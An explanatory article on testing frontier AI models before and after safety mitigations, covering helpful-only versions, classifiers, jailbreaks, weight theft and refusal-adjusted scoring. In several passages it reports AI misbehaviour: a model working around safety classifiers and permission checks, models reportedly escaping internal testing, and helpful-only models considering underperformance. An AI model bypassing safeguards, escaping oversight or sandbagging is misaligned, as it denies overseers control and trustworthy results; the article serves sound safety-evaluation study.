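# Assessing an AI model's risk before safety mitigations are added

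## What it means to test a model without its mitigations

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. A released model comes with protections against such uses. It refuses certain requests, and other software screens its inputs and outputs. Testing the released product therefore measures the model and its protections together. To find out what the model could do by itself, testers need a version without some or all of these protections.

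Mitigations, which laboratories often call safeguards, are the safety protections added to a model. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests the model without them, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests the same model with them. The pre-mitigation result serves as a baseline for judging what would happen if the mitigations failed, as they sometimes do.

The phrase "without mitigations" is ambiguous, though, because developers add protections at nearly every stage of building a model and cannot remove some of them later. Following one model through the process helps to show this.

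### Where each mitigation enters

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. They are the same model with different protections. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the release, they share identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make the model work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed in November.

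The model was first trained to predict text, including web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text written by other models. During this stage, called pretraining, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the data. Anthropic mentions filtering its data but does not present this as a safety measure. OpenAI does, stating in its public summary of the training data for its model GPT-6 Astra that it filtered the text "for quality and safety". It is uncertain how much such filtering can achieve. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that the biology a model needs for vaccine work could also help someone modify a pathogen. A model may also piece together a dangerous method from harmless-looking material that passed the filter, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further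 training.

A pretrained model only continues text. Anthropic then trained its model to be an assistant that follows the values in the company's "constitution", a document on how Claude should act. Refusal training usually happens at this stage. Developers show the model examples of refusals, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind they prefer. Like all training, this changes the model's weights. Developers filter training data to keep information out of the model, whereas they use refusal training to stop it from giving out information it has already learned. Testing without mitigations makes sense largely because that information may still be in the model.

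The remaining protections sit outside the weights. Classifiers are separate detection programs that scan requests and answers as they pass and block the dangerous ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers cover biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic concedes that they will also block some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin while it improves them. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, published by Anthropic, explains that some blocked queries to the June 2026 predecessor went to a less capable model instead. Mythos 5.1 also handled harmful requests better with the standing instructions that Anthropic places before each conversation on its own website.

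OpenAI describes a similar set of safeguards for its models, in which some classifiers analyze the model's internal activity as well as the text. It also searches past use for signs of abuse and acts against those responsible.

The next layer is account checks. A biomedical research group or a security firm can apply to one of Anthropic's verification programs and, once approved, use Mythos with looser restrictions in its own field. The last layer is the security of the weights. A thief could run the model on their own machines without classifiers or account checks, and could try to train the refusals out of it. Anthropic therefore lists controls against theft among its protections for models of this class, along with rewards for people who report flaws and a quick response to new jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals.

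### What "unmitigated" can refer to

Take some of these layers away and several different things can result, all of which people describe as the model without mitigations.

The pretrained model is the most literal version of a model without mitigations. It has had no assistant training, and therefore no refusal training, but the lack of assistant training also makes it hard to test. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4 for release, it left the pretrained version out of its comparison because outside experts found that version hard to use effectively. A poor result may mean only that the testers couldn't get the model to answer the question. The pretrained model also isn't free of every mitigation, because its training data still lacks whatever the developer filtered out.

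Developers more often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to carry out requests but not to refuse harmful ones. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that this model should refuse nothing and should be at least as capable as the finished product on uncontroversial subjects. They add that a company cannot always save a copy from before the safety training, because developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage. The company then has to build a helpful-only model for the tests. Real helpful-only models fall a little short of the proposed standard. The one that Anthropic made from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on what the company calls a small fraction of harmful biology tasks.

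Testers can also take the finished model and switch off the classifiers. The model will still refuse requests, because its refusals are trained into the weights. Something like this may have happened in Meta's cybersecurity tests. Bowen and colleagues were puzzled that Meta described its models as running "without guardrails" although they still refused requests. They were also concerned about Anthropic's older label, a "low-refusal" version, because the company did not say how often the model refused.

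The wording is most confusing for Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users. Anthropic writes in one place that it "has no safeguards" and in another that it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable. The test results fit the second description, since Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. Anthropic used the helpful-only snapshot for its expert trials on weapons and for several automated biology tests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. So "no safeguards" can at most mean that the outer layers were off. To understand what a number in such a document measures, a reader has to find out which version produced it.

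The term "base model risk" is also easy to misread, because engineers use "base model" to mean the pretrained model. Here the term means the risk of the underlying model, whichever version a tester uses to assess it.

### Risk before and after, ability and tendency

Risk managers in many fields distinguish inherent risk, the risk before they count any mitigation, from residual risk, the risk that remains afterwards. For a swimming pool in the garden of a house with small children, the inherent risk is the chance that a child drowns when the pool has no fence or cover. A fence with a locking gate greatly reduces that chance, but somebody may still leave the gate open, and the chance that remains is the residual risk. The fence lowers the risk without changing the pool itself. The risk also depends on who is near the pool, since the same pool would pose little risk at a house nobody visits.

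The comparison carries over fairly well. A model's dangerous abilities are only part of its inherent risk, which also depends on who might want to use them and what else those people would need. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it says it cannot be sure the model has reached that level. With classifiers, access controls, weight security and other mitigations in place, it judges the residual catastrophic risk in this category to be "low, but still not negligible".

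Removing an AI model's mitigations is harder than imagining a pool without its fence. For example, if a developer filtered the training data, they can't easily produce a model that has read the removed material without training it again. In practice, inherent risk in AI usually means the risk before the mitigations that a developer can remove, which are roughly the ones an attacker might defeat.

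Risk assessment also distinguishes a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but declines has the capability without the propensity. Refusal training changes the propensity, and a helpful-only model undoes that change so that testers can see the capability.

For harm that a model might do on its own initiative, propensity is a large part of what testers need to know. Anthropic reports evidence of both capability and propensity for Mythos 5.1. In capability tests, the model was among the best the company has seen at completing covert side tasks without detection. The evidence about propensity comes from monitored use inside the company, where the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. It did this in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored,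 and it did so to finish the user's task rather than for some purpose of its own. A helpful-only model would be a poor guide to propensity because its makers have deliberately changed its tendencies, so testers need to measure behavior on the finished model even though they need the unprotected version to measure ability.

### From GPT-4 to the 2025 Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, compares two versions of one model. "GPT-4-early" was trained to follow instructions but had minimal safety mitigations, while "GPT-4-launch" had further training to be helpful and harmless. More than 50 outside experts in fields from chemistry to cybersecurity helped test early versions and later ones with mitigations still in development. GPT-4-early gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities and posed increased risks in planning attacks and finding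 websites that sold illegal goods. GPT-4-launch behaved much more safely in most cases, though OpenAI called its mitigations limited and, in some cases, brittle.

In the card, OpenAI publicly described how the model behaved before most of the safety work, alongside the version it was about to sell. The measurement was loose, because OpenAI picked the printed examples by hand, as it acknowledged, and assigned no overall level of risk to either version. GPT-4-early was also not entirely free of mitigations, since OpenAI had already reduced the amount of some unwanted material, such as erotic content, in the pretraining data. The automated tests OpenAI ran alongside the expert work measured how likely a model was to produce forbidden content when prompted for it, which doesn't separate the model's ability to write such content from its tendency to do so.

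In December of that year OpenAI (2023) turned the comparison into a scoring system in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks. The framework covered four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. In each category a model would be scored "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" for risk, once before mitigation and once after. For the first score OpenAI planned to test base models with carefully written prompts, as well as versions without mitigations that had extra training for the particular misuse. This went a good deal further than the testing of GPT-4-early, because testers would actively push the model towards the harm. They would repeat the tests as often as needed, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

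OpenAI used the post-mitigation score to decide whether it could deploy or keep developing a model, and the pre-mitigation score to decide how tightly to secure it. If a model rated "high" for biological weapons before mitigation, OpenAI could not deploy it until mitigations had lowered the rating to "medium". Letting only trusted parties use the model might be enough. The company's security still had to match the original "high" rating, because someone who stole the weights could bypass the mitigations. If a model rated "critical" before mitigation, OpenAI could work on it only to make it safer until there was enough protection to lower the rating to "high".

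The weak point was the score for the version with mitigations. OpenAI intended to run the same evaluations on both versions, looking for the worst known case each time. But a model that refuses every question on a virology test scores zero, the same as a model that doesn't know the answers. That score gives little idea of what a patient attacker with a new jailbreak would get. In its April 2025 revision, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI dropped what it now called "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model".

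OpenAI replaced it with two separate inquiries. In the first, testers measure capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using the best available tools and settings, to see whether it reaches one of two thresholds, High or Critical. (OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" because it said they had played no operational part.) The findings go into a Capabilities Report, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes is the new name for the old scorecard. If the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report must describe how severe harm could occur, match each route to particular protections, give evidence of how well these work and estimate the residual risk. The evidence might be how much effort a team of hired attackers needs to break through, or how long the company takes to block a new jailbreak.

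OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework and addressed the model's own tendencies more explicitly. It marked undermining safeguards as one of the subjects for further research and defines it as an "ability and propensity", so testing ability alone would not be enough to assess it.

The revision made it harder for outsiders to see how much OpenAI thinks its mitigations achieve. Under the 2023 scheme, an outsider could in principle have compared two ratings on a scorecard. Since April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, has judged the residual risk by weighing several different kinds of evidence. It then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

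## Why the risk is measured before mitigations are added

Anyone who gets past a product's safety mitigations has a model much closer to the version that almost never refuses than to the product itself. OpenAI therefore bases decisions about the product on tests of that version, even though customers never use it.

### How mitigations fail

The most familiar failure is ordinary misuse, in which someone opens an account and finds a way of asking that neither the refusals nor the classifiers catch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found one in every system it tested, though for some models the experts needed more time than before. The research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security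 Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably getting past the safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models, and that two of them withstood every attack it ran.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning, a service in which a customer supplies examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. Models learn to refuse through training, so more training can undo their refusals. Companies screen the examples for this reason, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the screening. They also noted in early 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restriction on the data.

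Theft of the weights would remove far more protection at once. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, cites this loss of safeguards as the reason to guard the weights of its most capable models. A study by the research institute RAND counted 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights and defined five levels of security against them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 is meant to protect weights that are a priority target for a nation state.

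Companies don't publish where they stand on that scale. In an undated talk titled *Security*, one speaker guessed that most leading laboratories had about finished level 2 and were moving on to level 3, which covers more advanced criminal groups and insiders. An intrusion that came to light in October 2026 provides a little more evidence. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how outside researchers used AI agents to enter the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached some sales, personnel and IT data but said they had not reached the model weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). A company presumably guards its weights better than its sales records, so the breach doesn't show that intruders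 could reach the weights.

Insiders who want to steal a model's weights already have access to the company. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that its security standard for more dangerous models had to withstand, according to the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs its handling of catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy, but the change shows that a company can meet its own standard while only partly protecting against a known threat. Some developers deliberately give up control of the weights by publishing them for anyone to download.

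Mitigations may also be missing inside the laboratory, sometimes without anyone knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could notice the gap from the records. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic concedes that someone seeking a weapon could probably have been hired.

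Anthropic later had another model search the conversations and flag any that looked dangerous. Nearly all of the flagged conversations came from its own staff or from deliberate safety testing. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it now thinks other such gaps are more likely to exist. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without its biological classifiers.

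The classifiers weren't running in either case, so nobody had to defeat them. A model can also escape. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations than it intends.

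### A simple model of the harm that remains

Some developers and outside researchers have started to use tests of safeguards to estimate residual risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they consider each control, how the controls work together, and the security of the surrounding infrastructure. A much simpler estimate, with invented numbers, is enough to show how the baseline is used.

Let H be the harm that would follow in a year if the model were available to everyone without protection. (Estimating H for a real model is difficult and takes more than test scores.) Let q be the chance that someone steals the weights during the year, and let p be the share of harmful use that gets past the mitigations as long as nobody has stolen them. Assume that theft leads to the full harm H. Then:

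residual harm = qH + (1 − q)pH

Suppose H is 100, the chance of theft is 5% and the mitigations let 2% of misuse through. Theft contributes 0.05 × 100 = 5, and misuse contributes 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9. The total is 6.9, and nearly three quarters of it comes from theft. Making the company's refusals and classifiers perfect would lower the total only to 5, while halving the chance of theft instead would lower it to about 4.5.

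If the next model is ten times as dangerous, so that H is 1,000, and the company protects it equally well, the residual harm rises to 69. Tests of the safeguards would look the same as before, since p hasn't changed. The company also couldn't get back to 6.9 by improving its refusals, because theft alone now accounts for 50.

A company that knows its mitigations stop 98% of misuse can't tell whether that is good enough until it has at least a rough upper figure for H. Suppose the company can tolerate a residual harm of 7. If H is 50, it can let through more than 9% of misuse. If H is 100, it can let through about 2%. If H is 150, theft alone contributes 7.5, so no refusal training or classifier can bring the total down to 7.

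A company also needs to know how much risk it is willing to tolerate. In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers the industry badly overconfident, criticized companies' published safety policies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, complaining that no company had stated this. In its 2026 framework, Google asks for mitigations that bring the residual risk to "an acceptable level", lists considerations for judging this, and acknowledges that the judgment is partly subjective.

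The conclusion that theft matters more than refusals is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look, because it assumes that theft releases all of H. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model might keep it to itself, and if the theft released less than about 38% of H, misuse would contribute more than theft. It is also easy to get p wrong, because p is a share of the harm and testers usually measure a share of the attempts. The 2% of attempts that succeed may well come from the most skilled and persistent people, who could do much more than 2% of the harm. If they account for 10% of it, misuse contributes 9.5 and theft 5.

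The formula can also include the other routes. An insider who copies the weights, or an internal platform with all protections off, adds to q. Publishing the weights sets q to 1, so the residual harm is H regardless of p. H stays in the formula in every case, so there is still reason to measure the baseline even if the ranking of theft and misuse no longer holds.

### Four combinations of capability and refusal

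Bowen and colleagues make the same case without a formula. They sort models by two test results: whether the unmitigated model has dangerous capabilities, and whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests. Each of the four combinations suggests a different decision about release. Several of these decisions depend on the difference between offering a model through an API, where customers send requests to the company's servers without receiving the weights, and publishing the weights.

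| | The finished model refuses consistently | The finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous capabilities** | Minimal risk. Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights. | May be safe to release. The company needs stronger mitigations before it releases more capable models. |
| **Tests find dangerous capabilities** | May be safe through an API with suitable restrictions. No outside access to the weights, very reliable safeguards before any fine-tuning service, and investment in security against theft. | No release of any kind until the company has stronger mitigations. |

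A company can't tell from the refusal result alone whether it can safely publish a model's weights. Two models could refuse equally well but differ so much in capability that it might be reasonable to publish the weights of one and reckless to publish the weights of the other. The capability result would tell the company whether the weights were safe to publish, but if they weren't, it would also need the refusal result to know whether it could safely offer the model through an API.

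The table's categories are more clear-cut than the evidence behind them. "No dangerous capabilities" means only that the testers found none, and Bowen and colleagues caution that tests can only give a lower bound on what a model can do. That matters most in the top left corner, because a company can't take back weights it has published. "Refuses consistently" could mean that the model refuses plain requests, or that it still refuses when skilled people try to get around its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want companies to test for the latter separately and call such tests essential for any model with dangerous capabilities.

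### A demonstration on four models from 2024

To show how the scheme would work, Bowen and colleagues applied it to four models then in wide use: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the exercise is now mainly of interest for its method.

The researchers had no access to versions of the models without mitigations, so they estimated capability from the finished products, using about 400 multiple-choice questions from the chemistry test WMDP-Chem. The questions cover knowledge related to dangerous abilities but are harmless enough that the models almost never refused to answer. The scores therefore gave a rough minimum for what the underlying models knew. OpenAI's two models got 70–75% right, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%.

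To measure refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone trying to make a chemical weapon might ask. They kept only the 39 that a separate screening model classified as unsafe. According to an automated grader, o1, Claude and Gemini complied with 10–15% of these requests and GPT-4o complied with 50%.

If the highest acceptable score on the chemistry test is 60%, the four models fall into three of the four boxes. GPT-4o has dangerous capabilities and often complies with harmful requests, so OpenAI should have strengthened its mitigations before releasing it months earlier. OpenAI's o1 has similar capabilities but usually refuses, so it might be safe to offer through an API if OpenAI secured the weights. Claude and Gemini score below the limit and usually refuse, and the authors suggest that they might be safe even as open-weight models.

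With a limit of 80%, all four models count as lacking dangerous capabilities and might be suitable for release. GPT-4o's 50% compliance is then a warning about OpenAI's future models rather than a reason to withhold GPT-4o. A company that tested only capability would miss this warning.

The verdict on the same model, GPT-4o, changed completely with the limit, and the demonstration gives no reason to prefer 60% to 80%. A later summary by the same researchers, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), calls the 60% limit and a 20% limit for compliance arbitrary, and describes the exercise as a proof of concept and "not a formal safety evaluation". A multiple-choice chemistry score doesn't show whether a model would help anyone make a weapon, so a limit on it has no obvious connection to harm.

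The refusal figures are also limited. With only 39 questions, 10–15% compliance amounts to about four to six answers, too few to rank the three more cautious models, though the gap between them and GPT-4o is large enough to take seriously. The researchers sent the questions unmodified and did not try jailbreaks, so even the low figures are weak evidence of how the models would respond to someone trying to get past their refusals. The demonstration does show that models with similar knowledge scores can differ greatly in compliance, as o1 and GPT-4o did.

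### Whether one sound argument is enough

Bowen and colleagues also discuss an objection to running both kinds of test. In many industries, engineers justify a system by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe to operate in a given setting. According to the objection, a company only has to show either that the model is unable to cause serious harm or that it reliably refuses to, and can stop testing once it has shown one of these.

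Google's framework partly follows this reasoning. If a model reaches none of the capability thresholds, Google considers its risk acceptable for that reason alone. If the model crosses a threshold for misuse, Google requires adequate security for its weights, and the risk that remains after mitigations must be acceptable before Google releases the model to the public.

Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should inform a company's longer-term safety strategy as well as support a safety case. Measuring refusals on a harmless model shows whether the company's methods work before it has to rely on them. Measuring capability in a model that refuses well helps people plan for when the refusals fail. This is sensible, but an objector could agree with all of it and still say that one argument is enough to release the model at hand.

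*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an argument that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it because the model is restricted. The argument also needs the claims that nobody will modify the model so that it can use those capabilities and that nobody will steal the weights. How much evidence each claim needs depends on how much harm could follow if it were false, so the argument is incomplete without some estimate of what the model could do.

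A company could try to avoid this by skipping the capability tests and assuming that its model is dangerous. Anthropic's precautionary treatment of Mythos 5.1 comes close to this. But acting on that assumption blocks some harmless work, and the assumption doesn't establish how dangerous the model is, which the company needs to know to choose the right level of security. Google, for example, recommends security slightly above RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams.

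The argument that a model cannot do something dangerous is stronger than the argument that it will refuse, because a real inability remains after a jailbreak or a theft. For a model that falls well short of every threshold, the objection seems right, and poor refusals are no reason to delay the release. The reply from Bowen and colleagues is weakest here, because refusal results from a weak model may not carry over to a stronger one with different training and more determined attackers. Testing refusals on the weak model is therefore useful practice, but limited.

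As a model approaches a threshold for a dangerous capability, it gets harder to be sure that the model lacks that capability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case adapted from one by Google DeepMind and lists reasons to doubt its claims. For example, a model with tools, memory and accumulated context might be able to act stealthily even if the version tested could not. Many of these doubts would defeat a safety case based only on inability, but they matter less when the case also relies on monitoring and other controls. The paper even says there are strong reasons to drop the inability argument. A company therefore has good reason to want working mitigations for a model near a threshold, even when its tests have found nothing alarming.

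The way safety engineers use safety cases also seems to conflict with the idea that testing can stop. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which criticizes AI researchers' use of safety cases from the standpoint of established safety engineering, calls them "dynamic documents". Google likewise repeats its full capability assessment if a new version of a model has become capable enough to undermine the earlier justification.

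Bowen and colleagues limit their argument to misuse. Propensity matters more for harm that a model might do on its own initiative. Google has set a threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it can't rule out their significantly undermining human control. It may still accept the risk from such a model if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensity to undermine control and the weights are adequately secure. Google doesn't give propensity this weight for weapons or cyberattacks.

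## How a version without mitigations is made and checked

To find out what a model can do, testers need a version that will answer their questions. Developers usually have to make this version, and it may still refuse some requests or may have lost some of the finished model's ability. Either fault lowers the test scores and makes the model look safer than it is.

### Why there is usually no "before"

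The term "pre-mitigation" suggests a stage in training when a model is fully capable but hasn't yet learned to refuse. In January 2025, OpenAI's advisers rated a version named "o3-mini (Pre-Mitigation)" as medium risk overall, according to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*.

For many models, no saved copy has the finished model's skill but never refuses, because developers mix ordinary training tasks, such as fixing a program, with requests that the model should turn down. A copy saved halfway through training is worse at programming than the finished model and still refuses some requests, though less reliably.

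Safety behavior is even harder to separate from capability in models that reason before they answer. OpenAI trained o3-mini to think about the company's safety policies when it receives a risky request, so the model decides whether to refuse with the same reasoning ability that it uses for science and programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work on good behavior from the choice of pretraining data through to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. This left no obvious point at which to save a copy of that later model from before the safety work.

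### What each substitute leaves in place

The easiest substitute is an earlier snapshot of the model, one of the copies that developers already save during training. But it lacks whatever the model learned afterwards and keeps any refusals it had already learned.

A helpful-only model takes more effort to make. A developer can do a separate training run without the refusal training, or take a model that already refuses and train the refusals away. A separate run costs more, and the resulting model may differ from the finished one in other ways. Training the refusals away starts with the finished model's abilities, but may damage some of them or leave some refusals in place.

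Anthropic's reports are unclear about how it made the helpful-only versions of its Mythos models. In the June 2026 test report for Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that it "trained away" the model's harmlessness. In the Mythos 5.1 report three months later, it describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards in one chapter and "reduced harmlessness training" in another. The second description fits the results better, because this version still refused some requests.

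Switching off the classifiers is the quickest option and doesn't change the model's weights. Some tests require it. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request about cyberattacks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The classifiers consistently flagged requests in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so testing Fable 5.1 would mostly have measured Opus 4.8's ability. Anthropic therefore ran those tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

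But turning off the classifiers does not remove the model's trained refusals. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, giving it 61 malicious programming requests ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of the time, but it completed 98.4% of a matching set of permitted security tasks. A low test score can therefore still reflect refusals, depending on how harmful the task appears.

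The nonprofit SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. OpenAI had disabled the filters for SecureBio's tests. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright. A "railfree" version, SecureBio's term for a helpful-only model with the filters also off, got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task. Its method would have been inconvenient to use in practice, but testing only the launch version would not have revealed the ability.

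None of these substitutes restores material that the developer filtered out before pretraining, so the baseline already includes the benefit of filtering. A developer that relies on filtering also needs to know how easily someone could undo that benefit with further training.

### Which version of Mythos 5.1 took which test

Anthropic mostly used the early helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for the weapons tests that tended to provoke refusals. The experts who worked with this snapshot also had web search and research tools. Anthropic used the final model for the automated tests related to new biological weapons. These tests involve predicting and designing biological sequences, and Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 did not refuse such tasks.

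Anthropic's test report is inconsistent about which version was tested. Its summary lists the final snapshot as the version used for all the risk tests, but the detailed account, which is easier to believe, describes the helpful-only snapshot and the reason for using it.

The name Mythos 5.1 also covers more than one setup, which helps explain why Anthropic's descriptions of its safeguards conflict. The safeguards were off in the tests of hacking ability, but in a separate audit of the whole system's behavior, Anthropic left every classifier running except those for cybersecurity.

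Anthropic saved the snapshot used in the expert trials earlier than the final model and gave it less harmlessness training. If it performed worse than the final model, either difference could be the cause. People who worked with it reported calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and few original ideas. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the final model but suspects they were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version.

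Anthropic cites some of these weaknesses as reasons Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a world-leading weapons specialist. If the final model is better than the snapshot, the trials made it look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic accepts that this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment and is working on the problem for future tests.

### Looking for reluctance in the transcripts

Even when a helpful-only model doesn't refuse a dangerous task, it might perform below its ability. A tester who sees only the score would then conclude that it can't do the task.

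To check Mythos 5 for refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort, Anthropic had another of its models grade 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version. A researcher then read the nine that stood out. In six, the helpful-only model considered whether to refuse, then decided to try properly. In two, both on the DNA-screening task, it reasoned that it should not try too hard to evade the screening. In the ninth, the model declined to use a trick that would have unfairly improved its measured result.

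Eight cases in 1,700 is less than half a percent. Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small, for three reasons. The model's doubts didn't seem to make its work worse. It also readily pointed out the limitations of its answers, so an expert working with it would probably have noticed any hesitation and overcome it. And several of the tests most important to the assessment involved harmless tasks, which would give the model no reason to hold back.

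The last reason is the strongest, since it doesn't depend on anyone detecting reluctance. The point about experts doesn't apply to automated tests, where nobody can press the model for a better answer. The transcript check mainly finds reluctance that shows in the model's words or work.

Anthropic did a smaller check on Mythos 5.1, with 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version. None scored above 1 out of 10 for deliberate underperformance, and the only odd one ended in gibberish. Anthropic also reported that this version occasionally refused tasks or underperformed. Those cases may have been rare or mostly outside the sample, but without a figure for how often they happened, readers can't tell how much they lowered the model's test scores.

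Making a model helpful-only might also change its character in other ways. Anthropic checked this for Mythos 5 by having another model conduct about 1,450 probing investigations of each version. It left willingness to help with misuse out of the comparison because it expected that to rise. Like the finished model, the helpful-only version very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The largest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views. For example, it would acknowledge that an AI shouldn't help with misuse and then help anyway. For this model, at least, helpful-only training seems to have affected refusals without making behavior worse in general.

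### Counting refusals as correct answers

Evaluators can also test a model that still refuses and correct the score afterwards. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra on four biology tests. Automated detectors picked out refusals and cautious replies that didn't fully answer the question. OpenAI then published a raw score, which gives no credit for refusals, and a refusal-adjusted score, which counts them all as correct.

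If c is the share of questions that the model gets right and r is the share that it refuses, then:

raw score = c

refusal-adjusted score = c + r

If the model had tried every question, its score would have been between its score with every refusal counted as wrong and its score with every refusal counted as right. Correcting for refusals changes whether the model is judged to reach the threshold only when the threshold also lies between these two scores.

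| Test | Questions | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI based the thresholds on how well human experts did. Astra passed the virology test and TroubleshootingBench on its raw score, so the correction didn't change either verdict.

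Counting refusals as correct answers raised Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test from below the 80% threshold to above it. The test has multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn by working in a laboratory or by knowing the right colleagues. The raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60 and the adjusted score to 54, so Astra refused about 16 questions and got about 6 wrong. The threshold is 48 correct answers, so Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right to reach it.

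If Astra had guessed randomly among the four choices on the refused questions, it would have added about 4 correct answers, for a total of 42, or 70%. If it had done as well on those questions as on the others, it would have added about 14, for a total of 52, or roughly 86%. Astra fails under the first assumption and passes under the second, and the published scores don't show which is closer to the truth. OpenAI had a helpful-only version of Astra, and giving it the same 60 questions would test this more directly.

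On ProtocolQA, which asks how to correct mistakes in published laboratory procedures, the refusals don't change the result. Astra's raw score is equivalent to about 45 correct answers out of 108. The adjusted score, which counts every refusal as correct, is equivalent to 49. That is still about nine short of the 54% threshold, which is a little over 58 correct answers.

Counting refusals as correct is cautious, because the adjusted score is unlikely to be lower than what the model could have achieved. But the score can be far too high, since a model that refused every question would get 100%. If OpenAI trained Astra to refuse the six tacit-knowledge questions it got wrong, its adjusted score would rise from 90% to 100%, even though it had learned nothing new about biology.

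This also makes it hard to compare successive models, because a higher adjusted score may reflect more caution rather than more knowledge. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and some of its adjusted scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes the increase mostly to safety training rather than to greater ability.

SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions and reports the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly, or c / (1 − r) in the notation above. On the virology test, which uses SecureBio's questions, a pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8% by this method, between OpenAI's raw and adjusted scores for the model.

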